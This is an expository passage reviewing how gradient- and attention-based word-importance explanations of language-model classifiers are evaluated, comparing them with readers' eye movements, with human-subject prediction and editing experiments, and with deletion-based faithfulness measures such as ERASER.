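A reader's eyes rest on one spot for a moment (a fixation), jump to another, and sometimes jump back to reread. An eye tracker records where each fixation falls and how long it lasts. A word's fixation duration includes any time spent rereading it. Some studies, such as *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026), count the backward jumps instead, because these jumps reflect rereading and the work of connecting a word with what came before.

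Treating fixation duration as a sign of importance relies on the eye-mind assumption, which the psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter set out in 1980. It holds that the eyes rest on whatever the brain is processing, and stay there longer when the processing takes more effort. In *A Comparative Study on Textual Saliency of Styles*, de Langis and Kang (2022) say there is good evidence for this in reading, but note that eye movements do not show when someone is retrieving a memory. Effort also differs from importance, since a word that takes effort to read, such as "Spielberg", may not matter to the reader's judgement.

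Fixations are also an imprecise record of which words a person has read. Readers take in roughly 21 characters around the point where their eyes rest, so they can read a short word without looking straight at it. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) used gaze data to improve reward models, which predict which of a language model's answers people will prefer. The reward models were more accurate when each fixation counted partly towards the neighbouring words than when it counted towards only one word. The best-fitting spread favoured text to the right of the fixation, as one would expect, because people who read from left to right take in more text on that side.

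Because some people read faster than others, researchers usually divide each word's fixation duration by the total for the sentence:

relative fixation duration of a word = time on that word / time on all words in the sentence

They then average the result over readers. If a reader spends 0, 210, 90, 300, 180, 60 and 360 milliseconds on the seven words of *A slow but wonderful film from Spielberg*, the total is 1,200 milliseconds. "Spielberg" then has a relative duration of 0.30, "wonderful" has 0.25, and "A", which the reader skipped, has 0.

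To compare these numbers with a model's importance scores, most studies use Spearman's correlation, which depends only on how the two sets of numbers rank the words. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of words and d is the difference between a word's two ranks. The result is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. If a gradient method put "wonderful" first and "Spielberg" second but otherwise agreed with the reader, ρ would be 0.96. Ranking the words by their number of letters would give 0.88 (using the version of the formula that allows for ties), even though one can count letters without understanding a word of the review.

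### Gradients from guessing masked words

In 2021, two researchers published the first comparison of gradients with fixation durations, using two collections of English eye-tracking data. In GECO, 14 people read an entire Agatha Christie novel. In ZuCo, 30 people read separate sentences from film reviews and Wikipedia. The researchers tested BERT and two lighter variants, DistilBERT and ALBERT.

None of these models was classifying anything. BERT learns about language by guessing words that the training procedure has masked, and the researchers took their gradients from that task. They masked the first token, calculated the gradient of the correct token's logit, and took its L2 norm at every position in the sentence. They did the same for the second token and each of the others, rescaled the results, and added them up:

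score of token j = Σ_i ‖∂(logit of the correct token at position i)/∂x_j‖

A high score means that the model's predictions about the sentence are sensitive to token j. In the Spielberg review, "film" could score highly because it helps the model predict the surrounding words, which would not show whether a classifier used it to label the review positive.

The table shows the average correlation with relative fixation duration. The attention weights come from each model's last layer.

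| Model | Gradient, GECO | Gradient, ZuCo | Attention, GECO | Attention, ZuCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| DistilBERT | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| ALBERT | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

For all three models, gradient-based importance correlated with readers' eye movements much more strongly than last-layer attention did. Shuffling a model's scores within each sentence reduced the correlation to zero, so the measure itself did not produce the agreement. The correlation varied a lot between sentences, with a standard deviation of about 0.39 in GECO and 0.22 in ZuCo. Both readers and BERT gave more weight to content words, such as nouns and adjectives, than to function words, such as "the" and "of".

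Wu, Bolliger and colleagues (2024) object in *An Eye Opener Regarding Task-Based Text Gradient Saliency* that this procedure doesn't resemble what the readers were doing. The model processes the sentence once for every token, each time with that token hidden, whereas a person sees the whole sentence. Some of the ZuCo readers also had a task, such as judging the sentiment of a review, which changes how people read.

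### Gradients from classifiers on the readers' own tasks

To remove the mismatch, Wu and colleagues gave real classifiers the same tasks as the readers. In one part of ZuCo, people read sentences from film reviews and rated the films. In another, they read Wikipedia sentences and looked for a particular kind of relation, such as that between a person and an employer. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned seven language models to sort the review sentences into three sentiment classes and the Wikipedia sentences into nine types of relation. They excluded the sentences the readers had seen from the fine-tuning data. They then took the L1 norm of the gradient of the correct class's logit.

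They repeated the calculation with pretrained models that had not been fine-tuned and with models whose weights were random. The table gives the average correlation with relative fixation duration.

| Model | Sentiment, fine-tuned | Sentiment, pre-trained only | Sentiment, random | Relations, fine-tuned | Relations, pre-trained only | Relations, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
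| BERT-large | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| RoBERTa | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| DistilBERT | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| GPT-2 base | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| OPT | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

The gradients of a working classifier correlate with how long people look at words. Wu and colleagues emphasise that matching the model's task to the reader's raises the correlation, as it did for six of the seven models on each task. But the gains are modest. For BERT-base on sentiment, fine-tuning raised the correlation from 0.55 to 0.61.

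The middle figure is the most revealing because a model without fine-tuning can't classify sentiment. Its final layer, which turns vectors into class scores, still has random weights, so its "positive" score has nothing to do with positive reviews. Yet the gradient of that score correlates with reading times at 0.55, so most of the agreement must come from something the model learned about words in general rather than from knowing which words express sentiment.

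BERT-large and RoBERTa were more accurate than BERT-base, but their gradients agreed less with readers' fixation durations. Prasad and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they compared integrated gradients with people's written explanations.

All these figures compare the model with an average reader. When Wu and colleagues compared BERT-base with each reader separately on the sentiment task, the correlations averaged 0.41, compared with 0.61 for the average reader. Averaging fixation durations across readers first removes much of the variation specific to each person, including random eye movements. The correlation varied widely between readers but was no higher for those who did the task more accurately.

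In *Every word counts*, Brandl and Hollenstein (2022) studied why some readers agree with a model more than others. They used eye-movement recordings of university students who read encyclopedia-style texts in 13 native languages and in English. Their main measure was attention in the first layer of three multilingual models, though they report that gradients gave similar correlations. For XLM-R, the average correlation with native readers ranged from 0.37 for English to 0.66 for Greek.

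Part of the variation came from how thoroughly people read. The eye movements of readers who skipped more words agreed less with the attention weights of multilingual BERT. On the English texts, agreement was also lower for readers with larger vocabularies, probably because skilled readers skip more. In these data, the model more closely resembled slow, careful readers, many of whom were reading in a second language. A high correlation with gaze is therefore not evidence that a model processes text as a skilled reader does.

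### Attention from other layers

The weak results for attention in the 2021 comparison all came from the last layer, where each vector already contains information from many words. In the first layer, the vectors have not yet mixed, so an attention weight corresponds more directly to a single word.

Another option, attention flow, combines the attention weights from several layers. It treats the network as a system of pipes, in which each attention weight sets the capacity of the pipe between a position in one layer and a position in the layer below. A word's score is the largest amount that could flow to it from a position in a later layer.

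Suppose a position in the second layer gives a weight of 0.6 to position A in the first layer and 0.4 to position B. Position A gives 0.5 to "wonderful" and 0.5 to "slow", while position B gives 0.9 to "wonderful" and 0.1 to "slow". Each route can carry only the smaller of its two weights. The route to "wonderful" through A carries 0.5 and the route through B carries 0.4, so the flow to "wonderful" is 0.9. The routes to "slow" carry 0.5 and 0.1, so its flow is 0.6.

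*A Cross-lingual Comparison of Human and Model Relative Word Importance* (Morger, Brandl and colleagues, 2022) compared first-layer attention, last-layer attention and attention flow with gradients computed from masked-word prediction. The study used five sets of eye-tracking data: GECO in English and Dutch, ZuCo, German textbook passages and Russian sentences. With BERT models trained on a single language, first-layer attention and attention flow matched the eye-tracking data about as well as gradients did in most cases, including on ZuCo and the German passages. With multilingual BERT, these two measures did slightly worse than gradients. Last-layer attention again did worse than the other measures.

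The results depended on the statistic too. Spearman's correlation compares rankings within each sentence. Morger and colleagues also used a regression, which predicts the fixation durations of all the words in a dataset together and requires a roughly linear relationship after taking logarithms. Gradients did worst in the regression for every model and dataset, worse even than last-layer attention.

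These gradients did not come from classifiers, but there is indirect evidence about classifiers too. In *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022) used the same two ZuCo tasks as Wu and colleagues later did. Attention flow in BERT-base, fine-tuned on each task, correlated with fixation duration at 0.63 for sentiment and 0.60 for relations. Wu and colleagues got 0.61 and 0.53 from the gradients of their own fine-tuned BERT-base. The two teams combined pieces of words differently, and other details also varied, so small differences between their results mean little. The figures don't support the idea that gradients match readers better than every kind of attention, although the last-layer attention of the fine-tuned BERT had correlations of only 0.03 and 0.08.

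Wu and colleagues think such choices also explain why earlier studies of attention contradicted one another. One study took the largest attention values from the last layer and found that models differed sharply from readers, while another averaged attention in the first layer and found a strong correlation.

In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) extended the attention comparison to newer and larger models. They recorded the eye movements of 24 people who read pairs of chatbot answers and chose the better one. They compared fixation durations with attention in BERT, RoBERTa, several versions of Llama, Mistral and three reward models, but did not test gradients. Attention in BERT and RoBERTa matched the fixation durations better than attention in the newer models did, possibly because BERT and RoBERTa use the words on both sides of a position, whereas models such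 as Llama use only the words before it. The match was weaker for Llama 3 and 3.1 than for Llama 2, and training Llama 3.1 to follow instructions generally did not improve it.

For each model, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues picked the layer that agreed best with the readers, which raises all the correlations. That layer was the first for BERT-type models but usually a middle or upper layer for the newer models, so a rule such as "use the first layer" may work for BERT but doesn't apply to Llama. The reward models agreed better with readers when they received the user's question along with the answer, as the readers had.

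### How much word length and frequency explain

In the 2021 data, a word's length predicted its fixation duration better than BERT's gradients did.

| Correlation between | GECO | ZuCo |
|---|---|---|
| Fixation duration and gradient | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Fixation duration and word length | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Gradient and word length | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Fixation duration and word frequency | −0.36 | −0.52 |
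| Gradient and word frequency | −0.48 | −0.65 |

Readers spend more time on long words because there are more letters to take in, and they often skip short, common words. BERT doesn't process words letter by letter, but its gradients are also larger for long words, which tend to be rarer and carry more content. Gradients and reading times will therefore correlate even if they have only word length in common.

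A partial correlation estimates how much agreement remains between two measures once a third is held fixed. With f for fixation duration, g for gradient and l for length, it is

(r_fg − r_fl × r_gl) / √((1 − r_fl²)(1 − r_gl²))

With word length held fixed, the figures in the table give an agreement of about 0.17 for GECO and 0.30 for ZuCo. These estimates are rough because the inputs are averages over many sentences, but they suggest that some agreement remains, though far less than the unadjusted 0.54 and 0.68. The adjustment may also remove too much agreement. "Wonderful" is longer than "but" and also matters more to the review, so holding length fixed removes some agreement that comes from meaning.

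Morger and colleagues found the same pattern in other languages. Word length correlated with fixation duration at 0.85 in German and 0.61 in Russian, while the models' importance scores reached about 0.8 and 0.5. Adding word length to a model's scores in the regressions improved the predictions considerably, so the scores had evidently not captured everything about length that matters to readers. For the chatbot answers, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues report a correlation of 0.43 between word length and fixation duration, or 0.49 for the answers on which all the participants agreed.

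In their 2022 study, Brandl and colleagues tested attention flow against two other simple predictors. One was each word's rarity in a large collection of British English. The other was the E-Z Reader, a psychological model that simulates eye movements using factors such as how common and predictable each word is. Neither uses information about the reader's task. The table also includes a CNN trained on each task, with word scores from layer-wise relevance propagation.

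| Predictor of fixation duration | Sentiment | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| E-Z Reader | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Rarity of the word | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Attention flow, fine-tuned BERT-base | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Relevance propagation, CNN | 0.26 | 0.18 |

On the film reviews, a list of word frequencies matched readers' eye movements as well as attention flow in BERT did. The E-Z Reader did slightly better than either of them and the BERT gradients of Wu and colleagues. On the Wikipedia sentences, attention flow did better than word frequencies and the E-Z Reader.

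Much of the agreement seems to come from distinguishing kinds of words. When Brandl and colleagues looked at one kind at a time in the film reviews, the correlation between attention flow and fixation duration fell to 0.16 for nouns, 0.16 for verbs and 0.12 for names. A measure can apparently reach a correlation of about 0.6 by giving "the" a low score and "wonderful" a high one, without predicting which of two nouns a reader will look at longer. An explanation of a classifier needs to distinguish between words as similar as two nouns, because a classifier that relies on "Spielberg" has a very different fault from one that relies on "film".

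The CNN's scores had the lowest agreement with readers in this table, but they best identified the words that matter for the task. Brandl and colleagues fed words to a fine-tuned BERT classifier one at a time, starting with those that a given method ranked highest, and tracked the probability of the correct class. The probability rose faster with the rankings from the CNN and another small network trained on the task than with those from any version of attention flow. These two networks concentrated their scores on a few words, whereas readers spread their time over the whole sentence. The experiment shows that a method can find the words a classifier needs without resembling human gaze, but not that the scores describe BERT faithfully, since they came from other networks.

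Part of the link between gradients and word length could come from how researchers combine the scores of word pieces. Morger et al. and Wu et al. both add them up, which favours words that the tokenizer splits. These tend to be long and rare, the kind of words readers look at longest, so adding raises their scores regardless of what the network has learned.

The effect of adding up the pieces' values is inferred from the method, and the evidence on its size is mixed. An untrained BERT-base already has a tokenizer that splits rare words, which could explain some of its correlation of 0.24 on the film reviews. However, Wu and colleagues added up the values in the same way for the untrained RoBERTa, which scored 0.04, and for the untrained BERT-base on the Wikipedia sentences, which scored 0.08. Adding is therefore unlikely to account for most of a correlation of 0.6, unless the untrained networks'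 erratic gradients hide its effect. Brandl and colleagues used the largest value instead and still found high correlations, but for attention flow rather than gradients. Recalculating the gradient correlations with the largest or average value would show how much adding contributes.

### Where gaze and marked words part ways

If fixation durations and human markings both measure importance, the words people look at longest should be similar to the words people mark. De Langis and Kang compared these two measures with each other and with integrated gradients from a fine-tuned BERT classifier. Twenty people read 90 short texts that were polite, impolite, positive or negative. Other people had already marked the words that conveyed the style of each text.

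To separate attention to style from ordinary reading, the researchers told participants that the next ten texts would all be in one style, such as polite, when two were not. A reader who expects politeness should look longer at the words that make a text rude. For comparison, other participants read the same text expecting its actual style. The surprise had a detectable effect on fixation duration, but a much weaker one than length did (t-values of 2.4 and 31.9).

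De Langis and Kang joined each function word to a neighbouring content word, then selected the stretches of text that scored above the median on each measure. They measured the overlap between these selections as intersection over union. The overlap was 0.26 to 0.31 both between gaze and marked words and between gaze and integrated gradients, and 0.05 to 0.06 across all three measures.

De Langis and Kang see gaze as a possible bridge between human and machine perspectives because it overlaps with both. But the observed overlaps are no higher than they would be if each measure selected half of the text at random, which would give an average overlap of about 0.33 for two measures and about 0.14 for three. Ties in the scores could prevent an even split and change these figures somewhat. The scores themselves were also mostly uncorrelated.

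In "Thank you for your kind comment", annotators marked "thank you", while readers looked longer at "your kind comment". Annotators also consistently marked phrases such as "please", but these did not reliably attract readers' gaze. Readers also spent a long time on names, usernames and film titles. People can recognise a polite phrase at a glance, so the words that most clearly justify a label may be among the easiest to read. An explanation method that matched gaze perfectly would then give those words a low score.

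The two kinds of evidence agree more closely when readers are looking for something specific. *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2024) used webcam recordings of people searching a paragraph for the answer to a question in English, Spanish or German. Annotators had already marked the answers, which averaged two or three words. The researchers measured the probability that readers fixated on a randomly chosen answer word for longer than on a randomly chosen word from the rest of the paragraph. A measure unrelated to the answer would score 0.5. Gaze scored about 0.6 in English and Spanish and about 0.7 in German.

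Poor recordings explain part of the shortfall. Webcams track the eyes much less precisely than laboratory equipment, especially when the reader wears glasses. On a small set of the English texts, volunteers with more accurate recordings reached a median of 0.77 to 0.81. But even perfect recordings would not isolate the answer, because people also have to read other words to find it.

The researchers then ranked five explanation methods for each of four language models in the three languages, first by agreement with the marked answers and then by agreement with gaze. The methods were gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation, first-layer attention, last-layer attention and attention combined across layers. The two rankings were significantly correlated in nine of the 12 cases, which suggests that cheap gaze data could sometimes replace marked words. The gradient-based methods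 generally did best against the marked answers, while first-layer attention tended to rank higher against gaze, so an evaluation based on gaze alone would favour early attention more than one based on the marked answers.

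## Experiments in which people use the highlights

If a classifier treats the word "Spielberg" as a sign of a positive review, highlights that reveal this agree poorly with the words people mark, but they could help a developer predict that the classifier will call a scathing review of a Spielberg film positive. Agreement scores don't measure this benefit, so researchers give people a task, such as predicting the classifier's answers, and compare their performance with and without highlights.

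### Guessing the model's answer

In the most common design, called simulation or forward prediction, a participant reads a text and guesses what the model will answer, whether or not that answer is right. The benefit of the highlights is

gain = share of correct guesses with highlights − share of correct guesses without them

The result depends on when participants see the highlights. Highlights shown while a participant is guessing the classifier's answer can give it away, since a brightly coloured "wonderful" suggests "positive" even to someone who has learned nothing about the classifier. If the highlights appear only during practice, the participant has to remember patterns from a few examples. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment by Hase and Bansal in which people saw 16 practice examples with explanations. None of the five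 explanation methods clearly helped them predict a text classifier's answers afterwards, and participants said they struggled to retain what they had learned.

A more basic difficulty is that people can predict an accurate classifier's output without understanding how it works. Suppose a two-class classifier labels 90% of reviews correctly, a participant judges 95% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. A participant who simply gives their own opinion will match the classifier on 86% of reviews (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05). If highlights based on a list of positive and negative words, rather than on the classifier, help the participant judge every review correctly, the match rises to 90%. The highlights then seem to have improved the participant's understanding of the classifier by four points, even though the participant now mispredicts every review the classifier gets wrong.

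Real studies often use models about this accurate. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, a 2025 paper on concept-based explanations, participants predicted answers for texts on which the models were 80% to 90% accurate.

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, connect this problem to belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether it is believable rather than logical. If all birds are animals and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly. People reject this argument more often than the same argument about cats, although both are valid. Time pressure makes the bias stronger, and crowd workers earn more per hour by working fast. When a simulation experiment asks these workers to predict the model's answer, they are likely to choose the answer they believe themselves. An explanation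 that highlights good reasons for that answer will then look useful whenever the model is right.

### Models that fit people's expectations and models that don't

To separate the two effects, González and colleagues included a model that people could not predict from their own beliefs. The task was reading comprehension, in which a model answers a question by picking out a stretch of a Wikipedia passage. They trained one BERT model to answer properly and another to follow an absurd rule, which was to answer with the first occurrence in the passage of the question's last word. The first model answered about 75% of the questions correctly, and the second about 15%. Some passages also contained a distractor, a sentence designed to fool models but not people.

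The experiment had 123 participants, who each saw 35 examples from a pool of 120 questions. Some saw no highlights, while others saw highlights on the ten tokens with the highest scores from either plain gradients or integrated gradients. The highlights were visible while participants guessed what the model would answer, and everyone saw the model's answer after each guess. The table gives the share of guesses that matched the model's, excluding each participant's first 15 examples, which were practice.

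| Model and passages | No highlights | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, ordinary passages | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Good model, distractors | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Rule-following model, ordinary passages | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Rule-following model, distractors | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Both kinds of highlight helped, though the gain from plain gradients on the good model with distractors was not statistically significant. Without highlights, participants never worked out the absurd rule. On ordinary passages, they chose the true answer 48% of the time and the model's answer 16% of the time. With plain gradients, they chose the true answer 6% of the time, so the highlights had led them to set aside their expectations.

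An experiment with only the good model would have favoured integrated gradients, whereas plain gradients did better on the rule-following model. González and colleagues take this as evidence that ignoring belief bias can lead to the wrong choice of method. But integrated gradients did better only when the practice examples were left out. With all 35 examples included, plain gradients did better in all four conditions, by 0.82 to 0.71 for the good model on ordinary passages. People apparently took longer to learn to use integrated gradients.

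The large gain on the good model may also be weak evidence of understanding. Participants picked the true answer 46% of the time without highlights and 88% of the time with highlights from integrated gradients. The highlights evidently helped them find the right answer in the passage, which would improve their predictions of any accurate model's answers.

In a second experiment, 48 people saw highlights from two models side by side and chose the model they thought would perform better. They chose correctly between the good model and the rule-following one 89% of the time with plain gradients and 95% with integrated gradients, a difference that was not significant. González and colleagues then replaced the rule-following model with a smaller BERT that answered sensibly but scored about 20 points lower than the good model. Participants were still right 85% of the time with plain gradients,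 but only 52% with integrated gradients, about what guessing would give.

Participants also explained how they thought the worse model would fail. In the harder comparison, about half of the comments on integrated gradients complained about irrelevant highlighted words, compared with about 15% for plain gradients. González and colleagues note that those words may have mattered to the model, in which case an engineer could have made better use of them than the crowd workers did.

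### Making a classifier change its answer

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues chose the task of telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, about which people have few useful beliefs. People get about 60% right, while the BERT classifier got 89.8%. The 173 participants first guessed the classifier's answer. They then had three minutes to edit the review so that the classifier would switch to the other class, without changing the guest's experience of the hotel. For example, they could replace "My husband and I" with "We", but they could not add a false complaint about rude staff.

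For 20 of the reviews, highlights appeared after the guess and changed as the participant edited. The other ten had no highlights, so they tested what people had learned.

| Explanation of BERT | Correct guesses | Answers changed, highlights visible | Answers changed, no highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% |
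| Weights from a simpler model | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| The same weights plus word lists | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% |

No explanation clearly improved people's guesses. Integrated gradients helped them edit the reviews, but only while the highlights were visible, and LIME didn't help. People paid attention to both methods. About half of the first edits with integrated gradients, and more with LIME, changed words with scores in the top 20%. Edits to the words that integrated gradients highlighted lowered the classifier's confidence more, which suggests that those words had more influence on BERT's predictions.

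The most useful explanation came from a linear classifier that Arora, Pruthi and colleagues trained to copy BERT's answers on about 13,700 other hotel reviews. This classifier gives each word the same weight in every review, and some participants also saw lists of the 20 words it associated most strongly with each class. These participants were much better at changing BERT's answers, even after the highlights were removed. Integrated gradients explain one review at a time, so readers must work out any general pattern themselves, and 20 reviews may be too few for that.

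These results conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments differed in timing and task. González and colleagues showed people the highlights while they guessed, and found that gradients improved their predictions. In the hotel experiment, people guessed before seeing the highlights, so the highlights could help only if people learned something from them that applied to the next review. The tasks also differed in that the answer to a reading-comprehension question is a phrase that can be highlighted, whereas no single phrase in a hotel review establishes that it is fake.

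### Recognising a text from its top words

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, compared more methods with a different task. They replaced all but the top 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 words of a text with dots and asked crowd workers for its label. Five workers judged each version, and a version counted as recognised if the correct label got more votes than any other answer, including "I don't know". The study used 100 correctly classified texts from each of two datasets, IMDB film reviews and AG News stories in four categories, with a separate BERT classifier for each dataset. The table averages the results over the five lengths, with more weight on the shorter, harder versions.

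| Method | Film reviews | News stories |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 82.3 | 82.0 |
| Plain gradient | 79.5 | 72.9 |
| Attention, all layers | 78.5 | 76.9 |
| Attention, last layer | 66.9 | 72.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 53.5 | 68.1 |
| Gradient times input | 52.1 | 71.5 |
| Random words | 42.9 | 64.1 |
| LIME | 39.0 | 62.9 |

Integrated gradients scored highest on both datasets, but its lead over the plain gradient was small on film reviews. Attention averaged over all layers did about as well as the plain gradient on film reviews and better on news, so this experiment doesn't show that gradients are generally better than attention either. Gradient times input and DeepLIFT, a related method that compares a network's activity on the text with its activity on a baseline, were not significantly better than random words on both datasets. LIME scored below random words. Lu and colleagues used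 the default software settings throughout, which may have lowered LIME's score because it needs many altered copies of a long text to give stable results.

The workers were guessing the true label, not the classifier's answer. The dictionary of positive and negative words would therefore do well on the film reviews too. A high score shows that a method picks words that help a reader guess the label, which is closer to plausibility than to an understanding of the classifier.

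Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 misclassified texts from each dataset and another 400 workers, bringing the total to 800. People recognised the true label less often with every method. This need not be a fault, because a faithful explanation of a wrong answer should often point people towards the wrong label. With integrated gradients, people still recognised the true label of half of the misclassified news stories from five words, compared with 29% for the plain gradient. Lu and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients found important words that the classifier could have learned to use. But words that reveal the true label may not explain well why the classifier got it wrong.

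People sometimes did worse when they saw more words. With integrated gradients, workers recognised 28 of the 100 correctly classified film reviews from a few words but not from a longer selection. One negative review was clear from five words, including "problem", but unclear from 20. A single added word can change the apparent meaning of a text, so the number of highlighted words can affect how useful a method seems.

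### How people misread highlights

All these experiments assume that people correctly interpret the importance score a highlight represents. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* by asking people to rate, from 1 to 7, how important a highlighted word had been to the model. The strength of the colour already showed the word's importance, so if people read highlights correctly, nothing else about the word should affect the rating.

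In the main experiment, 50 people rated one word in each of 150 English review sentences. The researchers chose the colours at random to separate their effect from that of the words. Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. People gave lower ratings in longer sentences, and their ratings drifted upwards during the session. They also rated strongly positive or negative words higher than the colour justified, which is belief bias again. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why it would matter.

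Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, then with 60 people and real scores from integrated gradients. Word length distorted the ratings in all three studies. Other effects were less consistent, and a word's position in the sentence affected the ratings only in German.

The effect of word length is a particular concern for gradient scores, which already tended to be higher for longer words in the comparisons with eye movements. If people then overrate those words, the bias toward long words will seem even stronger to them than it is in the scores.

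Neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems to people. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked 100 people to rate the importance of words in Wikipedia sentences. When the colours were random, a strongly highlighted "New" could make "York" seem more important, because people read the two as a unit. A strongly highlighted neighbour outside the phrase made the word seem less important by contrast. Neighbours also influenced ratings when the colours came from Shapley values, but the pattern of left and right neighbours was different. Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should use separate words at all, but they don't test a correction.

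Schuff and colleagues tried two corrections in their third study. One used the earlier ratings to predict how people would misread each word's highlight, then made the colour stronger or weaker to compensate. The other replaced colours with a bar above each word, so that longer words no longer had larger coloured areas. The bars removed the effect of word length. The adjusted colours removed the drift during the session, although that drift was not statistically significant with ordinary colours in this study. They also replaced the old distortion from word length with a new one. Neither correction fixed most of the other problems, so bars are a sensible but incomplete solution.

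### Highlighting whole sentences

Highlighting whole sentences instead of single words would avoid breaking up phrases such as "New York". *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) compared the two formats by asking people to label film reviews as positive or negative and Wikipedia articles as promotional or neutral. Participants saw no highlights, highlighted words or highlighted sentences, with 10% of the text coloured in both highlighted versions. The importance scores used to choose the highlights apparently came from SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, so the experiment compares highlighting formats, not gradient methods.

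| Highlights | Accuracy, film reviews | Accuracy, Wikipedia | Time for 50 articles, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 62% | 38 minutes |
| Words | 80% | 61% | 52 minutes |
| Sentences | 84% | 65% | 34 minutes |

People did better with highlighted sentences than with highlighted words on both tasks, but on film reviews they did best with no highlights. Zafar and colleagues suggest that highlights are more useful when the task is hard. They also call the advantage of sentences over words significant, but the difference in accuracy did not pass their corrected threshold in either dataset. The results come from only 43 completed surveys for film reviews and 39 for Wikipedia, so a few unusually careful or careless participants could have had a large effect.

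Integrated gradients can produce sentence scores in this way because its word scores add up to a change in the output, so it makes sense to sum them over a sentence. Summing gradient norms would mostly give long sentences higher scores. Even for integrated gradients, the evidence is mixed. Zafar and colleagues trained the same classifier twice from different starting points and found that the top sentences usually agreed better between the two versions than the top words did. But when they scrambled the classifier's final layers, the top sentences also changed less than the top words in most cases. This is a problem because an explanation should change when the classifier no longer works.

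Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a much larger advantage for sentences, but with a language model as the participant. The model predicted how three other models would answer a question about a Wikipedia passage, with or without an explanation of their answer to an earlier question on the same passage. Naming the most influential sentence raised its accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points, while naming the most influential word raised or lowered it by about one point or less. The influence scores came from altering the input, not from gradients.

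Hong and Roth also had a language model rewrite the selected evidence as a fluent sentence, which improved predictions by only about two points. A smoother description may be easier to read without making the model easier to predict. This is relevant to tools such as the one in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), which adds a written explanation to heatmaps from gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion.

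### Language models as participants

Replacing people with language models makes these experiments much cheaper, but it brings back the problem of prior beliefs. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the answers of text classifiers. The classifier had mislabelled half of the test texts, so always giving the true label would score only 50%. This is also a good safeguard in experiments with people, because participants can't do well just by knowing the true labels.

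On several datasets, the language models scored above 70% at predicting the classifier's answers when given only the task and the names of the classes. To reach that score, they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors without seeing any of its answers, presumably because the same texts misled both. Adding LIME highlights or other explanations made little difference for three of the four language models, and the pattern reversed for the fourth.

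Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_1" prevents this shortcut but creates another. Poché and colleagues tested a dummy explanation that just named the class the classifier had chosen. It beat every real method of the same type, because it revealed which label stood for which class.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a different substitute for people, a second network trained to imitate the first with and without explanations. The difference in accuracy gives an estimate of how useful the explanations would be to people. But a network that learns from thousands of examples can find patterns that a person would miss after reading 20 hotel reviews. People may also misjudge a word's score because the word is long or coloured red, which should not affect the network.

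## Tests that intervene on the model

Highlights can match the words people mark, agree with readers' eye movements and help people with a task even if the classifier did not use the highlighted words. To find out which words it did use, researchers have to remove words from the text, plant words whose effect they already know, or alter the classifier itself, and see how its answer changes. Gradient scores do very well in some of these tests and poorly in others, and the tests also have faults.

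### Deleting the highlighted words

If "wonderful" and "Spielberg" led a classifier to call a review positive, deleting them should make it less confident, and the two words alone should be enough to keep it confident. DeYoung and colleagues turned these expectations into two measures for ERASER:

comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the top words)

sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(top words alone)

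Here p is the probability of the class the classifier chose for the whole text. Suppose p is 0.97 for the whole review, 0.45 without the two words and 0.92 for the two words alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.52 and sufficiency is 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency. The results depend on the number of words deleted, so DeYoung and colleagues average both scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

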